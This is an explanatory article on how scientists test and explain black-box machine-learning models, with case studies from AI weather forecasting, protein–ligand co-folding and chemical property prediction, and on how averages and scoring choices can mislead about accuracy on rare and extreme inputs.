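# Testing and explaining black-box machine-learning models in science

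## Black-box models in science and the two questions asked of them

A black-box model is one whose outputs people can observe but whose way of producing them they cannot easily follow. Many of the machine-learning models that scientists now use are black boxes. Meteorologists use them to forecast the weather, chemists to predict how a drug molecule will fit into a protein, and physicists at CERN to pick unusual events out of billions of particle collisions. These models are often more accurate than older methods, but their users are left with two questions. How accurate is the model on unusual inputs, those least like the data it learned from? And why does it perform well where it does?

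### Fitting a model and scoring it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To fit, or "train", the model, researchers collect examples with known answers, such as past weather paired with the weather that followed. These examples are the training data, and the training distribution is the range of cases they contain and how often each kind occurs. A computer runs the model on the examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting rule exists only as the final values of the parameters, and nobody writes it down.

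A low error on the training data proves little, because a large model can get there by memorisation: giving a right answer by recalling a similar training case, not by a rule that holds for new cases. So researchers hold some of their data back and score the finished model on these test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the arithmetic. Suppose there are n test cases, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. If f is the model and ℓ measures the error on a single case, the score is

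(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

which is simply the average error. What the researchers want is a slightly different number, the error they would find on average over an endless supply of new cases. The score is a good estimate of it if the test data played no part in building the model, if the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases, and if there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions will sometimes do.

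The condition about the distribution is the one that causes trouble in science, because next summer's heatwave or next year's drug candidate may not come from the same distribution as the test set. When it doesn't, the test score is no guarantee of how accurate the model's prediction will be.

### Why the box is black, and what interpretability means

Anyone who has a black-box model can read its parameters. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind that Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues presented in *GraphCast* (2022), has 36.7 million of them, and a meteorologist could read them all and still not know how the model handles a cold front. GraphCast is a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, so each output depends on many parameters acting together. The network contains the relationships it has learned, but in what Murdoch, Singh and colleagues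 (2019) call "nonobvious forms" in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*.

Opacity is a matter of degree, though, and models outside machine learning can be opaque too. For decades, chemists have computed the energies of molecules with a formula named B3LYP. It is based on an earlier formula with just three mixing parameters, which that formula's inventor fitted to 116 data points. Even so, Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, describe the connection between those parameters and B3LYP's predictions as often opaque, and they attribute part of its success to errors that happen to cancel.

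Work on this problem is usually called interpretability, a term researchers have used for everything from heat maps to equations. Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning more narrowly as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that the data contain or that the model has merely learned. Which knowledge is relevant depends on the audience, so a doctor and a statistician may need different accounts of the same model.

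One way to understand how a model makes predictions is to build one simple enough to follow, but such a model tends to be less accurate when the data are complicated. The other is to apply a separate method to a black box after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. This explanation can misdescribe the model even when the model's predictions are accurate. Murdoch and colleagues therefore distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, also called faithfulness, which is how well the explanation captures what the model learned.

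### Weather models and co-folding models

AI weather models mostly learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with short-range forecasts from a physics-based model. The standard one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The first release of its successor is due towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). GraphCast was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. It takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, each with 227 values at each of about a million grid points, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Feeding each output back in as input for forty steps produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. The model contains no equations of atmospheric motion. HRES, the ECMWF forecast with which Lam and colleagues compared it,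 solves such equations on a supercomputer and takes about an hour. On weather from 2018, which was not in its training data, GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of one variable, one altitude and one lead time. Newer AI systems issue ensembles, sets of forecasts that span a range of possible outcomes, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes one that works in real time directly from observations, with no blended starting state.

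Co-folding models predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand, and most drugs are ligands. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known co-folding model, AlphaFold 3. The user supplies the protein's amino acid sequence and a line of text that encodes the ligand's chemical formula and bonds. One part of the network builds a table of relations between every pair of components. Another part starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step until a structure remains. This second part was trained to recover measured structures after noise had been added to them. It learned local chemistry from structures with a little noise and overall shape from those with a lot. The method produces sharp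 local detail even when the network is uncertain where parts of the structure belong, so a wrong structure can look as convincing as a right one.

Researchers usually score the predicted position of a ligand by ligand RMSD (root-mean-square deviation). They lay the predicted binding pocket over the measured one, square the distance between each ligand atom's predicted and measured positions, average the squares and take the square root. A result under 2 ångströms usually counts as a success. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. Squaring makes large misses count heavily. If 19 of a ligand's 20 atoms are off by 1 ångström and the other is off by 10, the RMSD is 2.4 ångströms and the prediction fails.

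By this measure AlphaFold 3 beat classical docking programs, which fit a ligand into a known protein structure, on 428 structures newer than its training data, even though the docking programs were given information from the solved structures. It is still unclear how much of that success is memorisation. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 newer protein–ligand systems and concluded that they largely memorise ligand poses. By contrast, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports accurate poses for ligands unlike those in the training data. The models also keep changing. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced a system with more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy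 on a hard test of generalisation. In *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, Colbert (2026) reports that the OpenBind project released an open-source model in August, along with 717 new structures for testing such tools.

### One answer without the other

A model can be accurate enough in unfamiliar conditions without anyone understanding how it works, and understanding a model does not guarantee that it is safe to use in those conditions.

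A simple model can estimate the chance that a July day in some town passes 38 °C by counting what fraction of past July days did. Anyone can follow this model, but it gives zero probability to any temperature above the town's record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out this defect in forecasts of this kind. In 2022, many places broke their records, and Google's WeatherNext 2, a black box, did far better than counting would. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), part of a continuing dispute over AI and weather records, found that WeatherNext 2 outscored ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat that year. These scores don't show what the network computes that makes it so good.

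Predictions can even become more accurate while the reasons behind them get worse. Sargsyan and Hsu describe how Medvedev and colleagues compared 128 formulas of the same type as B3LYP. In theory, such a formula derives a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons. Over the decades, the energies kept improving on standard tests, but the densities were most accurate around 2000 and then got worse. The result applies most directly to single atoms, and chemists have argued over how far it extends. Still, it supports the concern of one commentator, Hammes-Schiffer, that modern formulas "may be giving the correct energies for the wrong reason".

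Work on one question can still help with the other. *Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car whose network detects cyclists mainly by the two wheels of the bicycle. An engineer who learns this would think to test the network on bicycles with side bags that partly cover the wheels.

### Why scientists ask

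One reason to test a weather model on extremes is that they can do great harm. Extreme heat is among the deadliest climate hazards, and Van Velthoven and colleagues note that communities with little experience of severe extremes are especially vulnerable when a long-standing record is broken. There is some reason to expect a physics-based model to work in such conditions, since the equations of atmospheric motion do not change when a record is broken. A learned model is based only on a few decades of past weather, so researchers have to measure whether its skill carries over.

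Discoveries also tend to be at the edges of the training data. A chemist who wants a new kind of drug needs predictions for molecules unlike those in the databases, where the training data help least. *AI's black box problem*, by Malone, recounts how physicists at CERN have begun to use networks that learn what ordinary collisions look like and flag the ones that deviate. The ATLAS collaboration reported a search of this kind in 2024 and found no significant departure from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. If the search had found one, physicists would have needed to know whether to trust the network on a kind of collision that wasn't in its training data.

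Sometimes a model's apparent error reveals a fault in the data it is compared with. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, set out to study errors in GraphCast's six-hour forecasts. They noticed that on about 7% of days its morning temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were some 5 °C colder than those in the ERA5 reanalysis. The fault was in ERA5, which had used local weather station reports from the wrong hour, making the region appear too warm. GraphCast's forecasts largely did not reproduce this error, although its training data contained it.

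A prediction that serves as evidence also needs a known range of validity, just as a thermometer does. Murdoch and colleagues give the example of a model that was tested on patients from one hospital and may be less accurate at another. Sargsyan and Hsu's list of risks in quantum chemistry includes silent failures, in which a model returns a wrong answer for an unfamiliar molecule with no sign of error.

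Scientists ask why a model works partly to check it and partly to learn what it may have found. *Importance of Interpretability* argues that a black box fitted to a large dataset itself becomes a source of knowledge, which stays hidden if researchers take only predictions from it. Sargsyan and Hsu offer a modest example of such knowledge. Neural networks that pass information only between atoms within 5 or 6 ångströms of each other work well for a broad range of molecules and materials. This supports an old principle that electrons respond mainly to their immediate surroundings, and the failure of such networks on ionic systems shows where the principle stops holding. Philosophers dispute whether findings like this amount to understanding nature.

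Not every scientist values explanation so highly. The theoretical physicist David Sutherland told Malone that reproducibility matters more than interpretability, and Molnar's chapter grants that nobody needs an explanation from a system that reads addresses off envelopes, because years of use have shown that it works. These are fair reasons to care less about why a model gives its answers, but they don't settle whether the answers are right. A model can reproduce the same wrong answer every time, and success at a routine task like reading addresses doesn't show that a model will work on unprecedented extremes.

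### What an average hides

The standard test score is an average, so it can rank two models in the wrong order for someone who cares about unusual inputs. If 10 of the 1,000 inputs in a test set are unusual, for example, a model can do worse than another on those 10 and still have the higher score.

| | Mean error on 990 ordinary inputs | Mean error on 10 unusual inputs | Overall mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
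| Model A | 1 | 20 | 1.19 |
| Model B | 1.3 | 2 | 1.31 |

Model A's overall error is (990 × 1 + 10 × 20) / 1,000, or 1.19. Model B's is (990 × 1.3 + 10 × 2) / 1,000, or about 1.31. A would therefore rank above B on a leaderboard, even though its error on the unusual inputs is ten times B's. The ranking of the same two models also depends on how many unusual inputs the test set includes. A still has the lower overall error with 16 in 1,000, but B does with 17.

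GraphCast's performance relative to HRES varied with altitude. Lam and colleagues found that the targets on which HRES did better were disproportionately in the stratosphere, which was given the least weight in training. Without the top two of the 13 altitudes they compared, the share of targets on which GraphCast did significantly better rises from 90% to 99.7%. The headline figure of 90% therefore understates the model's performance for forecasters concerned with the surface and overstates it for those concerned with the stratosphere.

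Lam and colleagues could make that split because the data came labeled with altitude. The table above also requires a label that separates the 10 unusual inputs from the other 990, and most scientific data have no such label.

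## What makes an input unusual

Researchers use "unusual" in at least five ways, so they have to decide which one they mean before they label an input. An input may be rare, meaning that inputs of its kind seldom occur. It may be extreme, with a very large or very small value of some quantity. It may lie far from every training case. It may be new in one place although similar cases have occurred elsewhere. Or someone may have designed it to make the model fail. Researchers may call any of these inputs out-of-distribution, meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data, but a model that handles one kind can fail on another.

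### Rare, extreme and built on purpose

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, distinguish rare events from extreme ones. An event is rare if its probability is low, and extreme if the quantity of interest is very large. The two categories overlap so much that they are easy to confuse.

A typhoon can follow an unusual path without being unusually strong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, sorted 104 typhoons from 2020 to 2024 by the shape of their paths. Of these, 83 followed ordinary paths, 14 turned suddenly and 7 looped. One of the sudden turners, Khanun, made two sharp turns within five days in 2023, though it was weaker than the storms that the developers of the AI model Pangu-Weather had used to demonstrate its skill on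 extremes. Pangu-Weather's position errors on sudden-turning typhoons were on average 9.4% larger than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. Its errors were 13.5% smaller on ordinary typhoons and 32.9% smaller on looping typhoons, the rarest kind. Although there were only seven looping typhoons, this result gives reason to doubt that rarity alone explains the failures on sudden turns.

An input can also be extreme without being rare. To test a model of alloys, *A Knowledge Transfer Framework for General Alloy Materials Properties Prediction* (2022) held out the samples with the top 20% of values for the property being predicted, and found no great loss of accuracy on them. These samples are extreme in that property, but their inputs may look much like those of alloys with lower values.

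Deliberately built inputs can look the most ordinary. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from the real weather before Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They wanted a storm like Sandy, which turned west into the US East Coast in 2012. Because their weather model is differentiable, they could calculate how each number in the starting state affected the outcome, then adjust all the numbers step by step towards such a storm. Small changes were enough to make Fiona follow a track like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals (hPa) lower.

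Hakim and Agrawal meant such storms for uses such as emergency planning, but the same kind of search can be used to look for a model's mistakes. The input it finds may be so close to a real case that a check on distance from the training data would not flag it. Chemists build misleading inputs more directly, for example by mutating a protein's binding site so that the ligand should no longer fit.

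### How far is far

Chemists have had to define distance from the training data formally because regulators ask for it. A QSAR model (quantitative structure–activity relationship) predicts a property of a chemical, such as toxicity, from its structure. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, in force since 2007, allows such predictions where experimental data are lacking, if the model is valid. According to *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (2012), the test of validity comes from five principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2004. One of them, as quoted in *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models*, requires "a defined domain of applicability".

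The applicability domain is the region of chemical space that the training set covers and in which the model is suitable for making predictions. *Chemometric modeling of odor threshold property of diverse aroma components of wine* quotes the standard definition, under which a model should ideally predict "by interpolation not extrapolation", that is, only between known cases.

There are several ways to draw the boundary. The simplest is to describe each compound by a list of numbers, called descriptors, and accept a new compound if every number lies between the lowest and highest values in the training set. Another way uses distances. *Towards a generalized toxicity prediction model for oxide nanomaterials* accepts a new compound i if

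Dᵢ ≤ D̄ + Z × s.

Here Dᵢ is the compound's average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the training set. D̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the distances between the training compounds and their own k nearest neighbours, and Z is a number that the user chooses, 0.5 by default. The distance is Euclidean, which means the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each descriptor. If D̄ is 4 and s is 1, a compound at distance 5 is outside the domain with the default Z, which sets the limit at 4.5, but inside it with a Z of 2, which sets the limit at 6. *ExNCDIA* (2026), a model of drug side effects, uses a more generous rule. It places compounds on a scale where the most peripheral training compound is at 1, and accepts any compound up to 1.

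Checking one number at a time can miss an unusual input, because each value can be familiar while the combination is new. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 had a combination of northward wind and humidity that was unprecedented in the training data for that region, although neither was unprecedented on its own. As a result, the storm carried more moisture north than any storm there in the training data.

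The choice of descriptors matters even more than the rule. Suppose a model represents each element as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that element's position. The distance between any two elements is √2, so chlorine is as far from iron as it is from bromine, which is chemically similar to it. If the descriptors are instead the element's row and column in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, chlorine and bromine are close together. A model trained on everything except chlorine compounds and then tested on them would have to extrapolate with the first description, but might only have to interpolate with the second.

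### Leaving out an element

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran this test for much of the periodic table. For each element tested, they removed every compound that contained it, trained models on the rest, and used them to predict the formation energies of the removed compounds. They did the same with rows and columns of the periodic table and with types of crystal symmetry, for over 700 tests in all. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that always predicts the average of the test set, and negative for anything worse.

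Two of the models did surprisingly well on the left-out elements. In one large database, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of them, and XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so for 68%. Neither model had any data on how the missing element bonds with others, but their descriptors placed it near chemically similar elements. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a written description of each crystal, lacked this information because an element's symbol is just another piece of text in its input. It did well on a random test set but was the worst model in most of the left-out-element tests.

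Predictions failed mainly for compounds containing hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, and R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine. Li and colleagues traced the errors mainly to chemistry, because the relation between composition and energy in these compounds is very different and can't be inferred from other compounds. A shortage of training data didn't explain the errors, since accuracy across elements had little to do with the size of the training set. The errors were systematic, though. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were too high but had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, so a chemist could still have used them to rank materials.

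Predicting for a type of crystal symmetry left out of the training data was easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 every time. One reason is that a slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so training data with all the cubic crystals removed still contains many crystals that are nearly the same.

Li and colleagues found that most of the test materials lay in regions of descriptor space that the training data covered well, so most of the 700 tests measured interpolation. This matters for claims about scale, because on the few tests that did require extrapolation, more data or longer training improved the predictions little and sometimes made them worse. *Accelerated discovery of multi-elemental reverse water-gas shift catalysts* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a model found good catalysts containing elements absent from its training data. A chemist would call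 this extrapolation, but the model did it by interpolating between descriptors.

A test on held-out data can still be too easy if the training data contains similar examples. *Filter-Coupled Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression for S–N Curve Prediction* (2026) predicts how many cycles of stress a reinforced plastic will survive, using 81 measured curves for 40 materials. When the test held out individual curves, adding information about the materials raised R² from 0.562 to 0.607. But the training data usually included another curve for the same material, processed differently. When the test held out whole materials, the same addition lowered R² from 0.510 to 0.489.

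### Runs N' Poses

To get new test cases for co-folding models, researchers usually train a model on structures published before some date and test it on later ones. A later structure may still be very similar to an earlier one, however. Runs N' Poses, a benchmark by Škrinjar and colleagues, measures this similarity.

The test structures come from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures, and appeared there between the end of September 2021 and January 2025. Keeping only good-quality X-ray structures and removing near-duplicates left 2,600 systems, with 3,047 ligands of interest. The four models tested, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, all have a training cutoff of 30 September 2021.

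For each test system, they searched the older structures for the most similar one, scoring similarity as pocket coverage multiplied by SuCOS. Pocket coverage is the percentage of the protein's building blocks (residues) around the ligand that line up with residues around the ligand in the older structure. SuCOS measures how much the two ligands overlap in space, in both volume and chemical features. With a pocket coverage of 90% and a SuCOS of 0.8, the similarity is 72 out of 100. If the pocket coverage is the same but the ligand sits quite differently, with a SuCOS of 0.2, the similarity is only 18. A training case therefore counts as similar only if it has a similar pose in a similar pocket.

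A prediction succeeded if its ligand RMSD was under 2 ångströms and it scored above 0.8 on a measure of the distances between ligand and protein atoms. The second condition excludes predictions that put the ligand in the right place in a badly built pocket. About 8% of all predictions met the first condition but not the second.

For all four models, success fell as similarity to the training data fell. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than the others but showed the same decline. The decline also appeared in smaller subsets of the data, including one that kept a single system from each group of similar ones. It remained when the best of each model's 25 attempts was used instead of the one the model ranked first.

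To check whether the unfamiliar systems were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a conventional docking program on them. Given the true shape of the protein and the location of the pocket, it did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data. They also tried copying the most similar training structure, laying the new ligand over the old one as closely as its shape allowed. On the more familiar systems, this did almost as well as AlphaFold 3. The method can't be used in practice, because choosing which structure to copy required knowing the answer, but it gives an idea of how well recall alone can do.

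Success rates alone can't show whether the models recall old poses or have learned rules that hold only for inputs similar to their training data. Some errors do look like recall. In one, all four models built part of a ligand in the wrong mirror-image form, although the input specified the right one, perhaps because they were copying a group in the closest training structure.

More training data of the same kind did not help much. Boltz-2 has a later cutoff, June 2023, and was trained on more than 25,000 additional entries. More of the test systems therefore resembled its training data, but at a given level of similarity it was not discernibly better than Boltz-1. The models did better on ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes use and relatives of amino acids. These ligands accounted for most of the successes at low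 similarity. They occur in many different pockets, so variety in the data seems to help where quantity alone does not. Most drug-like molecules do not have that many close analogues in the training data.

### Why the usual thresholds missed the overlap

Developers of co-folding models had used other measures to check for data leakage, the presence of test answers in the training data. One was sequence identity, the percentage of amino acids that match when two protein sequences are lined up. Researchers commonly treat a protein as new if it is less than 40% identical to every protein in the training data. But related proteins can fall below 40% and still have the same fold, pocket and way of binding a ligand.

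The other measure compares molecular fingerprints, which are lists of the small fragments in a molecule. The similarity of two fingerprints is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in either. If two molecules have 40 fragments each and share 30, their similarity is 30/50, or 60%. The validation of AlphaFold 3 used a threshold of 85%, so these two would count as different, even if they bind the same pocket in almost the same position. One measure compares only proteins and the other only ligands, so neither includes how the ligand sits in the protein, which is what the model has to predict.

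By the stricter measure, 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50 to something in the training data, although every structure is newer than the training cutoff. In PoseBusters, the benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 beat classical docking, 87% of complexes also exceed 50.

The choice of measure may also explain a result that seems to contradict Runs N' Poses. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 structures of one class of drug targets, from protein families outside its training data. They found no clear link between accuracy and similarity to the training set. But they measured similarity by sequence identity and fingerprints, and accuracy could still depend strongly on similarity as Škrinjar and colleagues measured it. The two papers agree on Boltz-2.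 Zhang and colleagues found that it improved mostly on the 73 structures that its training data had come to include, with no significant difference on the other 180.

### Taking the strongest cyclones away

The direct way to find out what a model would have done without a particular training case is to remove the case and retrain the model. Comparing test cases by similarity cannot show this. Retraining takes too much computation for most large models, but Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did it with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little computation to train. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

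Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, the researchers removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5 on the five-point hurricane scale. To test the effect of simply having less data, they made another dataset by removing a quarter at random but keeping the strong cyclones. Two more datasets lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained 25 models, five on each of these four datasets and five on the full one, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

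The models whose training data included strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts from the models trained without them, the storms stopped strengthening near the limit of the training data and barely got below 980 hPa. When the forecast began from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. They were as good as the others on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, and their forecasts contained no sign of the error. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm when the actual storm was a Category 5.

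The training data contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics. These did not help, and Sun and colleagues think this is because such storms work differently. Lower pressure is closely linked to stronger wind in a tropical cyclone, but the link is much looser in a midlatitude storm. The training data therefore included such low pressures, but not in combination with the wind and other conditions that accompany them in a tropical cyclone.

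Removing strong cyclones from just one ocean harmed the forecasts far less. The models forecast intensification for all the storms tested in that ocean, and many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, the forecasts for 3 of 13 storms were about as good as with the full data. FourCastNet could evidently use what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to forecast them in another.

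Newer models are better at cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that Google DeepMind's FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, though it still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) presents WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from a historical database of cyclones. It is ahead of leading operational models by a day or more of lead time on both track and intensity. But these models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success doesn't show whether they could forecast one without such examples.

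### Dubai, April 2024

The rain in Dubai was a natural version of the one-ocean experiment. In the ERA5 data, an average of 60 mm fell in 12 hours over a 100 by 100 km square. The most in the same square between 1979 and 2020 had been 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm. A third model, FuXi, forecast the right time and place but only about 25 mm of rain.

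Sun and colleagues consider two ways GraphCast could have exceeded the local record. It could have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai to a stronger one, or it could have applied what it learned from storms in other regions, which they call translocation. The training data contained storms of the same type that had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They therefore call the Dubai storm a regional gray swan, and reserve "global gray swan" for a storm stronger than any similar one in the training data from any region.

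Retraining GraphCast from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers altered some of its training data and trained the finished model a little further. They capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in storms of the same type outside Dubai and left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30 mm. The researchers reasoned that the change should not have affected this forecast if GraphCast had been extrapolating from local storms. The model still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its accuracy on global weather hardly changed.

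This is good evidence that GraphCast applies the same relationships in different regions. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation than the cyclone experiment, because the heavy rainfall was capped rather than removed. The altered data still contained powerful storms, but with falsely low rainfall, so the model learned that such storms bring no more than 30 mm. This could have overridden an ability to extrapolate as easily as an ability to transfer. Sun and colleagues do not rule out some extrapolation.

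They also looked at five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. All were within the global range of the training data, which went up to 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. It did badly on these storms even though it did well on one with nearly twice the local record.

Some of that shortfall may come from smoothing rather than from how unusual the storms were. AI weather models tend to smooth out small-scale detail, more so at longer lead times, and this lowers any sharp peak in rainfall. FuXi forecast 44 mm for Dubai one day ahead, well above the local record, so the storm's novelty cannot have been the main reason FuXi's five-day forecast was low.

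Whether a prediction counts as transfer depends on how one measures distance. Dubai is geographically far from the storms that GraphCast apparently learned from, but the network converts each weather state into an internal representation, where a storm over Dubai may be close to similar storms elsewhere. If so, what looks like transfer between regions is interpolation inside the network, much as a model with good descriptors interpolates when chlorine is left out of its training data. Sun and colleagues offer this only as speculation, and testing it would require examining GraphCast's internal representations.

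## Measuring accuracy on rare and extreme cases

Comparing models by their average error on rare events alone can put the wrong model first. This problem is central to a dispute over record-breaking weather. In April 2026, one group of researchers reported that a leading physics-based model still beat AI models on weather records. In October, another group reported that AI models beat a physics-based ensemble on record heat. The two groups compared different kinds of forecast, scored them differently and checked them against different data, and each of these choices affects the result.

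### Weather records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, built a test set of record-breaking local temperatures and winds. For every grid cell on land outside Antarctica, and for each month of the year, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each grid cell at each moment separately.

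The study compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. All three are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time, with no probabilities. Over the whole of 2020, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

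The AI models' forecasts were also too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the old record. The AI models predicted fewer records than occurred, whereas HRES predicted about the right number. Zhang and colleagues compare this behaviour to an "implicit (soft) cap" on the forecasts. They think the AI models interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas HRES can extrapolate because it uses physical equations.

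Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated part of the test on a coarser grid and found that GraphCast's two-day forecasts caught only about a third of the 2020 heat records in ERA5. It is less clear that the models miss records because they cannot extrapolate.

### Why a good forecast can miss every record

Deterministic AI weather models usually learn by minimising squared error, and the choice of training score affects the forecasts. The World Meteorological Organization's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* warns that some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth. To see why, suppose that on certain days there is a 20% chance of 42 °C and an 80% chance of 36 °C, and that the old record is 40 °C. The single number with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes,

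0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 36 = 37.2 °C.

A model that has learned the odds perfectly therefore forecasts 37.2 °C on all of these days. It never predicts a record, although the temperature sets a record on a fifth of them. On those record days, its forecast is 4.8 degrees too low.

A forecast of 42 °C every time is exactly right on record days, but its mean squared error over all days is 0.8 × 6² = 28.8, compared with 0.2 × 4.8² + 0.8 × 1.2² = 5.76 for the mean forecast. A test that includes only the record days therefore ranks the worse forecast first. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who expects such a test does best by exaggerating.

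A growing shortfall can arise in the same way. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this for an ideal forecast of the mean, μ. If the test keeps only outcomes Y above some threshold u, the average error is

μ − E[Y | Y > u],

where E[Y | Y > u] is the average of the outcomes that remain. This error is negative, because the test has thrown away the lower outcomes that went into μ. Raising u discards the lowest of those that remain, so their average can only rise or stay the same, while μ does not change. The proof covers one forecast situation at a time, and real curves pool many. Still, it means that a shortfall which grows with the record margin is no proof of a cap. Such limits can exist, as the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones demonstrated, but this pattern alone cannot reveal one.

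The forecaster's dilemma does not explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model. If that run were like a random draw between 42 °C and 36 °C with the right odds, it would forecast the right number of records, but on days when a record fell it would still forecast 36 °C four times out of five. Its mean squared error on those days would be 0.8 × 6² = 28.8, which is worse than the mean forecast's 4.8² = 23.04, and its average shortfall would be the same 4.8 degrees. Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's low error on records to a single run not shrinking towards the mean. By this arithmetic, that can't be the whole reason. HRES must also have had better information about those days, a tendency towards extreme forecasts, or a more favourable standard of comparison.

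To address the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues compared the models on precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. Exaggeration raises recall but lowers precision. They also compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on cases where both models had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better on both tests.

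### Two accounts of the same weather

The choice of reference data matters because no estimate of past weather is free of error. Two such estimates are ERA5 (resolution about 31 km) and HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast (about 9 km). In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and checked each model against its own kind of data, ERA5 for the AI models and HRES-fc0 for HRES.

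Van Velthoven and colleagues checked every model against both. The table gives root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts for the 2020 records in ERA5.

| | Checked against ERA5 | Checked against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat records, HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Heat records, GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Wind records, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind records, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

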